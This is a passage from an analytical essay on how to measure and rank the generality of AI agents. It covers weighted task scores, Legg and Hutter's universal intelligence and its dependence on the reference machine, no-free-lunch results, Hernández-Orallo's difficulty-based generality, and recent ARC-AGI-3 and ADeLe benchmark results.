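If A scores at least as high as B on every task, A's weighted total is at least as high under every weighting, because multiplying both scores on a task by the same weight keeps A at least level, and so does adding up the results. Conversely, suppose A's total is at least as high under every weighting. One weighting puts all the weight on the first task, which makes the total just the score on that task, so A scores at least as high there. The same argument works for each of the other tasks, so A weakly dominates B.

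Two agents are therefore incomparable exactly when some weightings favour one and some favour the other. If A and B each outscore the other on some task, putting all the weight on either task favours the agent that scores higher on it. Conversely, if one weighting favours A and another favours B, neither agent weakly dominates the other.

Suppose one agent scores 0.9 and 0.4 on two tasks and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. If the first task has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, their totals are 0.4 + 0.5w and 0.7 − 0.2w. These are equal when w is 3/7, or about 43%. The first agent ranks higher when w is above 3/7 and lower when w is below it. With equal weights, the first agent leads by 0.65 to 0.60.

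Requiring every task to have a positive weight still doesn't determine which agent ranks higher. With a weight of only 0.01 on the first task, the second agent leads by 0.698 to 0.405. But if one agent dominates another, any positive weighting gives it a strictly higher total. Such a weighting therefore keeps every ranking that dominance gives and adds rankings only where neither agent dominates the other.

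Comparing the shares of all weightings that favour each agent doesn't avoid the need to choose. In the example, 4/7 of the possible values of w favour the first agent, but that calculation treats every value of w as equally plausible, which is a choice of the same kind.

Adding up weighted scores can also prevent an all-rounder from ever ranking first. Suppose one specialist scores 1 and 0 on two tasks, another scores 0 and 1, and an all-rounder scores 0.4 on both. No agent dominates any other. If the weights sum to 1, the all-rounder's total is always 0.4, while at least one specialist gets 0.5 or more. So the all-rounder can beat either specialist under some weights, but no weights put it first. Ranking the three by their lowest score would put it first, and that rule never contradicts weak dominance either. Anyone who thinks a general agent should be reasonably good at everything has a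 reason to reject weighted totals altogether, not just particular weights.

### Counting every task equally

Equal weights look like the neutral choice. For task sets, they amount to ranking agents by how many tasks they can do. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, found three axioms that lead to exactly this ranking. They were writing about freedom of choice, not about the abilities of agents, and wanted to compare the sets of options open to a person. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, sets out their theorem. It covers rankings that are reflexive and transitive and that satisfy these conditions:

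1. Indifference: any two sets with a single option each rank equally.
2. Strict monotonicity: two different options together rank above either of them alone.
3. Independence: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other.

An example with four options, a to d, shows why only counting satisfies all three conditions. By indifference, {a} ties with {c}, so adding b to both makes {a, b} tie with {b, c}. {b} also ties with {d}, so adding c to both makes {b, c} tie with {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} ties with {c, d}. Swapping one option at a time in this way works for sets of any size, so sets of equal size always tie. By strict monotonicity, {a, b} ranks above {a}, so adding c to both ranks {a, b, c} above {a, c}. Since sets of equal size tie, any set of three options ranks above any set of two, and the same reasoning ranks any larger set above any smaller one.

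Indifference is the hardest axiom to accept for tasks. It makes sense for freedom, because a person with only one option has no choice, whatever that option is. But if an agent can do only one task, it still matters which task that is. Indifference would rank an agent that can only add 1 and 1 equally with an agent that can only translate novels. Indifference is also the only axiom that forces the weights to be equal, which reduces the ranking to counting tasks. Ranking task sets by total weight satisfies strict monotonicity and independence for any positive weights.

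Near-copies cause trouble for the other two axioms. Strict monotonicity counts seven-digit sums as a real addition to six-digit sums. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) reports that Pattanaik and Xu raised this objection themselves, with the example of offering a red car to someone who can already choose a blue one, which the axiom counts as more freedom. The problem with independence is less obvious. Suppose one agent can only do six-digit sums, another can only translate letters, and we rank them equally. If both learn to do seven-digit sums, independence keeps them equal, even though the translator now has two different abilities and the calculator has two near-copies.

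Pattanaik and Xu later proposed a ranking that takes similarity into account. As Ryan describes it, we sort the options into as few groups as possible, so that every option in a group is similar to every other, and then count the groups. Suppose two kinds of sum are similar if their lengths differ by at most one digit. An agent that can do five-, six- and seven-digit sums then scores two, because the five- and seven-digit sums can't share a group. If it can also translate letters, it scores three.

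Klemisch-Ahlert's proposal, another in Ryan's survey, describes each option by a list of numbers and gives no extra credit for an option that lies between options already in the set. An agent that can drive safely at 30 and 50 kilometres an hour would get no extra credit for also being able to drive at 40. Both proposals deal with near-copies, but they need information that the axioms don't supply, about either which tasks are similar or which numbers describe them. Pure counting also needs such information, though less visibly, because the count depends on how someone has divided the tasks.

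### Infinitely many tasks

Tasks in an infinite numbered list can't all have equal weights, since equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Some families of tasks are too large even to list, such as one driving task for every possible speed, and most tasks in such a family must have zero weight. Because the weights add up to 1, at most two tasks can have a weight of 1/2 or more, and in general at most n can have 1/n or more. Every positive weight is at least 1/n for some n, so we can list every task with a positive weight by going through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The family is too large to list, so most of its tasks are not on this list and have zero weight.

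We can still spread the weight evenly by giving equal ranges of speed equal weight and each single speed zero weight. But which ranges are equal depends on how we describe the tasks. Suppose each task is to drive 60 kilometres at a set speed between 30 and 60 kilometres an hour, which takes between one and two hours. One agent can drive at any speed up to 40, and another at any speed from 45 upwards.

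| | Even spread over speeds | Even spread over journey times |
|---|---|---|
| Manages speeds up to 40 | 33% | 50% |
| Manages speeds from 45 | 50% | 33% |

Both columns use the same tasks, each with a "uniform" weighting, but they rank the two agents in opposite orders. Anyone who wants equal weights for a continuous family of tasks has to say which quantity to spread evenly, and why.

### Weighting tasks by simplicity

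The best-known attempt to find non-arbitrary weights for infinitely many tasks gives more weight to simpler ones. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. They turn it into a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
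- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. The rewards define the goal, so an environment is a task in the sense used here.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed universal computer called the reference machine.
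- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of program length halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. No program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1.

Legg and Hutter defend these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward a preference for simple patterns. An agent with this preference will tend to do well if simple environments carry most of the weight.

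The weights reflect how complex an environment is, not how hard it is. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its complexity gives it little weight, even though any agent can succeed in it.

Their measure ranks pairs that dominance leaves unranked. Deep Blue plays chess very well, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight, and Deep Blue scores poorly in other environments. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after which observations. The learner scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit regularities in many simple environments. This ranking matches the ordinary judgement that Deep Blue is narrow, a result that inclusion couldn't give. A version of the learner that remembers two steps instead of one scores higher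 still, because it can learn, for example, to alternate between two actions in an environment that rewards the agent only when it changes its action.

The measure is less helpful with people. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and suspect that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. The score also can't be computed exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) seeks a practical test, but describes the measure itself as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value without settling on it.

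Simplicity may be the wrong basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One reason to hesitate is that the razor concerns which hypothesis to believe. If simple environments really are more common, it can help an agent judge what kind of environment it is probably in, but not how much it matters that the agent succeeds there. A program describing the task of treating a wounded patient would be much longer than one describing the task of flipping between two buttons, but few people would conclude that the button task should count for more.

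### Changing the reference machine

Even if we accept simplicity as the basis, the weights depend on the reference machine, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if we first give it a translator, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of that translator. This bound is usually reassuring, but here each extra bit of program length halves a task's weight, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

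A much smaller change to the reference machine is enough to move Deep Blue above the simple learner. Given any reference machine, we can build a new one on which the program "0" describes chess against a fixed opponent. Every other program starts with an extra 1, which makes it one bit longer, and then works as before. Chess now has a weight of 1/2, and the weights of all other environments have halved. If Deep Blue wins every game and so earns the full reward, it scores at least 1/2. The simple learner, which always loses at chess, scores less than 1/2, because the remaining weights add up to at most 1/2 and no agent can earn the full reward in every environment.

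Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggest limiting how complicated the machine can be, which would probably exclude one with a built-in chess command. Among simple machines, they expect the choice to matter little for highly capable agents.

Leike and Hutter later proved how bad the problem can get without such a limit. Their main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all environments using these weights. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence if the same reference machine supplies the weights for both the agent and the measure. If the weights differ, it can rank almost last. To prove this, Leike and Hutter construct an environment based on AIXI's first action. An agent that takes that action never gets any reward again, and an agent that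 does anything else gets the maximum reward forever. If this environment is given 99.9% of the weight and the rest is spread as before, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

They also prove that for any chosen computable agent, even one that does nothing, some weighting gives it a score very close to the maximum. This weighting puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent acts as the chosen agent would, and gives no reward after the first departure. Any agent that departs from that behaviour loses nearly all of its possible score, so the chosen agent is close to optimal.

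The theorem on weightings explains why reversals like these are possible. Over all computable environments, no agent dominates any other, so if two agents behave differently, each ranks higher than the other under some weighting. Leike and Hutter show further that a single weighting can make an agent that does nothing score nearly as high as the best agent.

These weightings are plainly rigged, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. Their existence doesn't show that sensible weightings disagree, but nobody has a good definition of a sensible machine. One proposal requires that the new machine and a standard one can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. But someone still has to choose the standard machine, and some rigged machines need only short translators. For example, a machine can make AIXI follow a chosen policy for as long as the policy's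 expected reward stays above a thousandth of the maximum, and still run the standard machine's programs with about 10 extra bits. Markus Müller looked for a stable way to weight the machines themselves, based on how short a program they need to imitate one another, but no such weighting exists.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning methods perform equally well on average when every possible pattern they might have to learn gets equal weight. This seems to imply that no learner can be more general than any other.

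For example, an agent might see four binary digits one at a time and try to predict each before it appears. There are 16 possible sequences. Whatever the agent predicts at each step, half of the sequences that begin with the digits seen so far will match its prediction, so every agent averages two correct predictions out of four across all 16. This average doesn't show that an agent that always predicts a repeat of the last digit does very well on 1111 and badly on 1010, while an agent that predicts a change does the reverse.

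*The Relativity of AGI*, by Angshul Majumdar, concludes from these theorems that there is no general learning without a particular distribution of tasks. That is right if we rank learners by their average performance, but the theorems don't show that all distributions are equally reasonable. Giving every sequence equal weight makes each digit like the toss of a fair coin, so the past contains no information about the future. No learning method could help in such a world, so none comes out ahead.

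Legg and Hutter make the same point in reply to Bruce Edmonds, who had argued that the theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter's weights aren't equal, so the theorems don't apply. If the sequences 0000 and 1111 have more weight than the rest, the agent that predicts repeats does better than average.

The coin-toss weighting looks even stranger when extended to endless sequences, because each one has weight zero. The full set of endless sequences is too large to list, but the ones a computer program can produce can be listed, so their weights add up to zero. Equal weighting therefore ignores every prediction task that anyone could set by writing a program.

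Weights based on simplicity don't automatically avoid the problem. For agents scored over only a fixed number of steps, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which every agent gets the same score. Each of its programs starts with a string of digits that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment, and every scrambling has equal weight, so the agent's choices make no difference to its average score. Ranking learners at all requires treating some ways the world might respond as more likely or more important than others.

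### Small changes in the weights

Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* defines an AGI, relative to a given distribution of tasks, as an agent that meets nine conditions. A task's weight in the distribution is the chance of drawing it in a random test. The breadth condition requires the agent to reach the pass mark on a randomly drawn task with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. Two other conditions require that earlier experience and access to tools each raise the average score by a fixed amount.

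The relativity theorem states that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. Its proof puts all the weight first on a task the agent does well, then on one it does badly. With all the weight on the second task, the agent fails the breadth condition if its score is below the pass mark. But doing well on the first task doesn't establish that the agent meets all nine conditions, because it might still gain nothing from experience or tools. The argument works if we also assume that some agent meets every condition under some distribution but fails a task in the pool. Moving all the weight to that task then means the agent is no longer an AGI.

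The proof of Majumdar's fragility theorem shows that shifts in the distribution larger than δ can invalidate AGI, which is much weaker than the claim drawn from the theorem, that arbitrarily small shifts can. The size of a shift is the largest change it makes to the weight of any set of tasks. The proof moves a share of the weight from the whole pool to a single task that the agent fails. The agent's failure rate is then at least as large as the share moved, so breadth fails if that share is larger than δ.

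The claim is false for breadth in many cases. Suppose δ is 5% and the agent fails 1% of the time. A shift of 3 percentage points in the weights can raise its failure rate to at most 4%, so it still passes. Only an agent already at the 5% limit could fail after an arbitrarily small shift, as with any pass mark. Another of Majumdar's conditions may be more fragile. It requires the agent's stated confidence to match its success rate at every level of confidence, however rarely the agent reports that level, so a tiny change in the weights could break the match at a rare one. But the proof doesn't use that condition.

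The theorem that universal robustness is impossible has a similar gap. The robustness condition allows an agent's score to drop sharply on a small share of tasks when someone rewords or otherwise alters them. But the proof treats a drop on any share, however small, as a violation, so it works only if the tolerated share is zero.

Another of Majumdar's theorems is correct, and follows from the reasoning about weightings above. Across all distributions over a finite pool, an agent's lowest possible average is its score on its worst task. So requiring a minimum average under every distribution means requiring that minimum on every task. This requirement is coherent, though it may be too demanding for any agent to meet in a large pool. Majumdar is therefore wrong to infer that no coherent definition of AGI can include it.

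The paper's last main result is that no procedure can always tell from an agent's description whether it is an AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have limited time and computation. If the pool of tasks is also finite, a tester could in principle run the agent on every task and add up the weights. So the proofs give good reason to state the distribution behind any claim about average performance, but not to think such claims are hopelessly unstable or impossible to check.

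### Is every single score arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no choice of weights could be good enough. They consider an agent generally intelligent to the extent that it can reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings. To turn this into a number, someone would have to divide tasks into types, weight the types, measure performance on each and combine the results, perhaps with a rule that penalises serious gaps. The resulting model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but they think there will always be another, about equally plausible model that gives a very different result.

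They also doubt that anyone could remove the human bias from the list of tasks. People favour the tasks and surroundings that suit them, and these are a tiny part of what is possible. We can't detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, so we would do badly on a list drawn up by a dolphin. They think an attempt at an unbiased list would either fail or produce many different composites that are equally justified.

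The argument is convincing as a warning against a precise universal score, and the speeds and journey times above are a small example of it. It is less convincing about rankings, because two models can give very different scores and still rank two agents in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognise this when they say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They also accept that reducing intelligence to one scale loses less information when different abilities are strongly correlated.

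A common reply is that a purpose can justify a weighting. Suppose the two tasks in the first example are translating letters and interpreting phone calls. A law firm whose work is 70% letters should prefer the agent with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, which averages 0.75 against 0.56. A helpline with 20% letters should prefer the other, which averages 0.66 against 0.50. These choices are not arbitrary and don't conflict, because each organization is choosing an agent for its own mix of work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, since they say general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest.

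The weights can also come from an actual environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it. Google's self-driving system, for example, would be safer to ride with than AIXI, which would have to learn about roads from scratch, but it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Weighting tasks by how often they come up on Earth would rank the two systems very differently from weighting all computable environments by their simplicity.

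Weighting tasks by how often they come up can give too little weight to rare but important ones, such as landing a plane with a failed engine. The mix of tasks also changes as people hand some of them over to machines, so weights based on today's work may be wrong in a few years. Most importantly, weights chosen for a purpose rank agents by how well they serve that purpose, which may not be how general they are. For someone who only wants to win at chess, all the weight belongs on chess, and Deep Blue ranks near the top. A ranking by generality needs a broad purpose, and people will disagree about which one to use, as the different weights in AGI scorecards show.

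They don't have to agree completely, however. We can rank one agent above another if it wins under every weighting that anyone involved considers reasonable, and leave the pair unranked otherwise. This gives a partial order that ranks more pairs than dominance and requires less agreement than a single score. For example, neither Ana nor Carla, two of the neighbours from the earlier table, dominates the other. Ana leads by five marks on each of three jobs, while Carla, the joiner, leads by four on putting up a shelf. Ana therefore has the higher total whenever the shelf has less than 5/9 of the weight. People who all weight the shelf below that can agree that Ana is the better all-round helper, even if they disagree about how much cooking matters compared with tax returns.

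## Can a scale of difficulty separate generality from capability?

We can also order tasks from easiest to hardest, instead of weighting them, and look at where an agent starts to fail. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues proposed calling an agent fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. That level is the agent's capability. An assistant that handles every simple request and no hard ones is fully general but not very capable. A program that solves some very hard problems but fails at trivial ones is less general, though it may be more capable.

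### Why even scores can mislead

The proposal starts from two agents that each attempt six tasks. The first scores 0.75 on three tasks and 0.5 on the other three. The second scores 1 on three tasks, 0.75 on one and 0 on two. Both average 0.625, but the variance is 0.016 for the first and 0.203 for the second. Someone who takes "general" to mean "even" would call the first agent more general.

Each task in the example consists of four items, each marked right or wrong, and both agents get 15 of the 24 items right. If we sort the items by subject, the first agent gets every item in one of the four subjects wrong. If we sort them by difficulty, the second agent is reliable on the easy items and fails mostly on the hard ones, while the first is about equally unreliable at every level. The low variance came from how the items were grouped into tasks. By the 2021 definition, the second agent is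 closer to being general.

*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) describes other faults of variance. An agent that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6 has four times the variance of one that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, although its scores are only twice as high. Dividing the standard deviation by the average removes that difference, but it doesn't help with pass-or-fail results. If an agent passes a share p of its tasks, the variance is p(1 − p), so two agents that pass the same share have the same variance, whichever tasks they pass.

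### Two numbers from one curve

The 2021 measures need a difficulty for each task, written h. They summarise an agent by a curve and calculate two numbers from it:

- ψ(h) is the agent's average score on tasks of difficulty h, from 0 to 1. With pass-or-fail tasks, it is the share the agent can do.
- Capability, Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh, is the area under the curve.
- The first moment, M = ∫hψ(h)dh, is larger when more of the agent's successes are on hard tasks.
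- Spread is √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality is 1 divided by spread.

The formula for spread compares the agent with a fully general agent of the same capability. Since ψ can't exceed 1, M is smallest when the agent succeeds at everything from 0 to Ψ and at nothing harder. M is then Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero. Moving successes from easy tasks to hard ones raises both M and the spread.

Suppose the curve never rises as it goes from 1 for the easiest tasks to 0 for the hardest. We can then treat the difficulty at which the agent starts to fail as a random variable, with ψ(h) as the chance that it is above h. Capability is the average of this variable, and spread is its standard deviation.

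The table shows four agents with a capability of 5 on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| What the agent can do | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing beyond | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| A share that falls steadily from 100% at 0 to none at 10 | 16.7 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| Half the tasks at every level | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything beyond | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

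For the agent that can do half the tasks at every level, 2M − Ψ² is 50 − 25 = 25, which gives a spread of 5. All four agents would get the same average score on a test with equally many tasks at each level. But on a test with only easy tasks, the first agent would pass all of them and the last would pass none.

An agent can become more capable without becoming less general. If the second agent's curve moved two levels to the right, so that it succeeded at every task up to level 2 and then declined as before, its capability would rise to 7 and its spread would stay at 2.9.

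Generality in this sense can fall when an agent learns something. Suppose the fully general agent in the first row learns one in ten of the tasks between 5 and 10 and forgets nothing. Its capability rises to 5.5, but its spread rises from 0 to 1.5, so its generality drops from infinite to 0.67. The measure therefore ranks the agent as less general than before, which inclusion doesn't allow. Capability can't fall in this way, because learning new tasks without forgetting any never reduces the area under an agent's curve. Generality measures how well difficulty predicts which tasks an agent can do. An agent that fails at everything is perfectly predictable and has a spread of zero, so its generality means little unless capability is reported too.

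### Why fully general agents are always ranked

A fully general agent can do exactly the tasks whose difficulty does not exceed its capability. If A and B are both fully general and A is at least as capable as B, A can do every task B can. Any two fully general agents can therefore be compared by their task sets, and their capability alone determines how they rank.

Conversely, if two agents are incomparable, no scale of difficulty can make both fully general. Suppose A can do task x but not y, and B can do y but not x. If x is easier than y, B isn't fully general, because it fails the easier task and passes the harder one. If y is easier, the same is true of A. If the tasks are equally hard, neither agent is fully general. If one task set contains the other, a scale that makes both agents fully general is easy to build. The tasks both agents can do come first, then those only one can do,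 then those neither can do. Two agents are therefore incomparable exactly when they don't share an order of difficulty.

The sociologist Louis Guttman studied the same pattern in questionnaires and tests in the 1940s. On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one. For example, someone who can do long division can also multiply and add. A person's total score then shows exactly which items they passed. Real results rarely fit this pattern perfectly, so later versions such as Mokken scaling allow for chance.

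Nesting depends only on the order of the tasks, but spread also depends on the distances between them. Suppose we measure difficulty by the time a person would need. One agent can do every task that takes less than an hour, half of those that take one to three hours, and none that take longer. Another can do every task that takes less than six hours, half of those that take six to nine hours, and none that take longer. Measured in hours, their spreads are 1 and 1.5, so the first agent is more general. Measured in doublings of time, their spreads are about 0.8 and 0.3, so the second agent is more general.

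*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay on measuring AI progress, argues that we cannot tell which spacing is right. Results can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap comes from assumptions built into the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, assumes that scores on every benchmark rise along the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the results give only the order of the models. If the essay is right, we can ask whether an agent is fully general, but comparisons between agents that are not may depend on an arbitrary choice of units.

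### People, rats and neural networks

The 2021 researchers applied their measures to several existing sets of results. They rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1 so that they could compare tests with different ranges of difficulty. An agent that does equally well at every level of difficulty scores 0, and a fully general one scores 1.

In one test, 496 people attempted 23 mazes, whose difficulty the researchers could calculate from features such as their size. The average generality was 0.31, and about 13% of people scored below 0, meaning that they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. Some individuals were very general even though no single factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variation in the results. A factor analysis can't identify these people because it describes the group as a whole.

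In the second test, 48 people and 12 programs tried to complete series of letters. Difficulty depended on how long a program must be, and how long it must run, to produce the series. People averaged 0.45 for generality, and the more capable ones tended to be more general. Two of the programs, built around arithmetic progressions, performed very well overall but were less general than most people, because they could solve hard series that followed such a progression but failed on easy ones that didn't.

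Animals took part in two of the tests. In one, rats had to tell a new odour from up to 71 they had already smelled. Most did about equally well however many odours they had to remember, so their generality was close to 0. This is evidence against the idea that a rat can remember only a fixed number of odours. In the other test, people, macaques and six neural networks identified distorted pictures of objects. People were the most capable and the most general. Only people and macaques were right more than 60% of the time on all the least distorted pictures. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.92, but the researchers warn that the narrow range of difficulty may have produced it.

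These results show that the two measures can diverge. They are much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because each test used only one kind of task. A person who can solve every maze up to a certain size is general at mazes. To call an agent general across mazes, odours and letters, we would need to know which maze is as hard as remembering forty odours, and we can't work that out from a separate scale for each task.

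Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, apply the idea to language models. They argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence, because doing so doesn't require assuming that intelligence is a real property or that some fixed set of tasks captures it. They also make a good case for using the whole curve. Two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so evaluators can't use the average to predict how either will do on a different mix of tasks.

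However, the formula Dhar and colleagues use doesn't measure what they intend. It replaces the 2021 spread with the dispersion of an agent's successes around their average difficulty. An agent that can do everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder then has a spread of 3.2 instead of 0. So does an agent that can do nothing up to 5 and everything from 5 to 10, because its successes are just as tightly clustered. A small spread therefore doesn't show, as they say it does, that an agent succeeds on the easier tasks and then declines cleanly. The formula also penalises capability. An agent that can do everything up to 10 has a spread of 9.1, so it counts as less general than one that stops at 5. The argument for the curve still holds, but the 2021 formula is the better one for calculating the generality of language models.

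### Difficult for whom?

The 2021 measures work for any scale of difficulty, but people and machines may need different scales. A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index ran into this problem when its developers added people in nine tiers, from the average person to committees of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, which has abstract puzzles with coloured grids, and close to chance on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. No single index can reproduce both orders of difficulty, so the developers left eight benchmarks that people find easy out of the one-dimensional version.

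They then gave every model and every tier of people a separate score for each of four abilities, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. This version predicted held-out scores far better than the single index did. As of August 2026, the best models had higher science scores than every tier of people. In fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. The science score may reflect breadth of recall more than skill at doing science, because its tests reward knowing facts from a whole field. On multiple-choice chemistry questions, for example, chemistry experts got 43% right and the best model got 81%.

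These positions are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker had a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis found different axes. One added assumption was that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, so some of the rankings among people were assumed rather than found in the data. Even with the added assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the tiers of people differently from the rest. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence.

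The contrast between people and machines was even sharper on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games. In each game, the player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules, controls and even the goal without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that people could solve every game, while the highest score among leading models in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

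The two figures measure different things. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed it. A single person might fail many of the games, so the 100% describes what a group can do when each game goes to someone who can complete it. The models' scores also depend on how many moves they use. A model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level. But inefficiency doesn't explain the low scores. The test stops a model after about five times the human number of moves, so any level it completes earns at least roughly 4%. With a total of 0.50%, Opus 4.6 can have completed at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted so that later levels count for more.

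The tasks that are hard for people can be very different from those that are hard for machines, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme example. It solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that members of the public complete in minutes. On a scale based on human performance, GPT-5.6 Sol is not fully general, because it does poorly on games that are far easier than the conjecture. On a scale based on what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, the games are harder than the conjecture, so the people who solved them but could not prove the conjecture are not fully general.

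Part of the difficulty came from the test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning from one turn to the next and condense long histories. No leading model on the leaderboard had got past that game's first level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups for which the foundation now reports results. Under the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

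The setup greatly affects scores. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November with the adapter, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup. ARC Prize lists Fable at 97.72% without naming the setup, but the gap suggests that this score came with the adapter.

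| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.72% (probably) |

Fable is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard setup and probably behind with the adapter. If each setup counts as a separate task, the two models are incomparable even on the same games.

With the adapter, these games are no longer hard for the best models. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A scale based on machine performance would have put the games near the top in March and near the bottom by September, although the games hadn't changed. Difficulty based on who passes therefore depends on the group tested, just as correlations between tests do. A scale based on the tasks themselves, like the ones for mazes and letters, would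 avoid this problem, but each of those covered only one kind of task.

### Several scales of difficulty

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), is meant to provide such scales for many kinds of task. Each task gets 18 demand levels instead of a single difficulty, covering abilities such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. A written rubric defines the levels on each scale. Levels run from 0, for tasks that barely need the ability, to "5+", for tasks that demand more than the highest level the rubric describes. The first version has 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which makes 289,944 demand levels in all (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026).

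The rubrics describe what a task demands, not who can do it, so the levels shouldn't change when better models arrive. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, contrasts this with scales calculated from the results of a group of models. If every model in the group has a given ability, or none does, that ability doesn't explain any differences between them, so a statistical analysis won't find it. The team makes the same complaint about the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale depends on the models and benchmarks in its data.

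The demand levels also predict results. The researchers used them to estimate each of 15 language models' chance of success on new items. When they compared an item a model got right with one it got wrong, the first had the higher estimate about 82% of the time for familiar kinds of task and 80% for kinds left out of the predictor's training. Guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the scales capture something that carries over between tasks. But the models are old, with OpenAI's o1 among the most advanced, and the team calls for newer versions.

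When difficulty is measured on several scales instead of one, agents can again be incomparable. Suppose each task demands some level of reasoning and some level of scientific knowledge, and an agent can do the task only if it reaches both levels. A person who reaches level 4 in reasoning and 2 in knowledge can do a pure reasoning task at level 4. A model that reaches 2 in reasoning and 5 in knowledge can't do that task, but it can do a pure knowledge task at level 5, which the person can't. Neither agent's task set contains the other's, even though each agent is fully general on each scale, since it can meet every demand up to its limit and none beyond.

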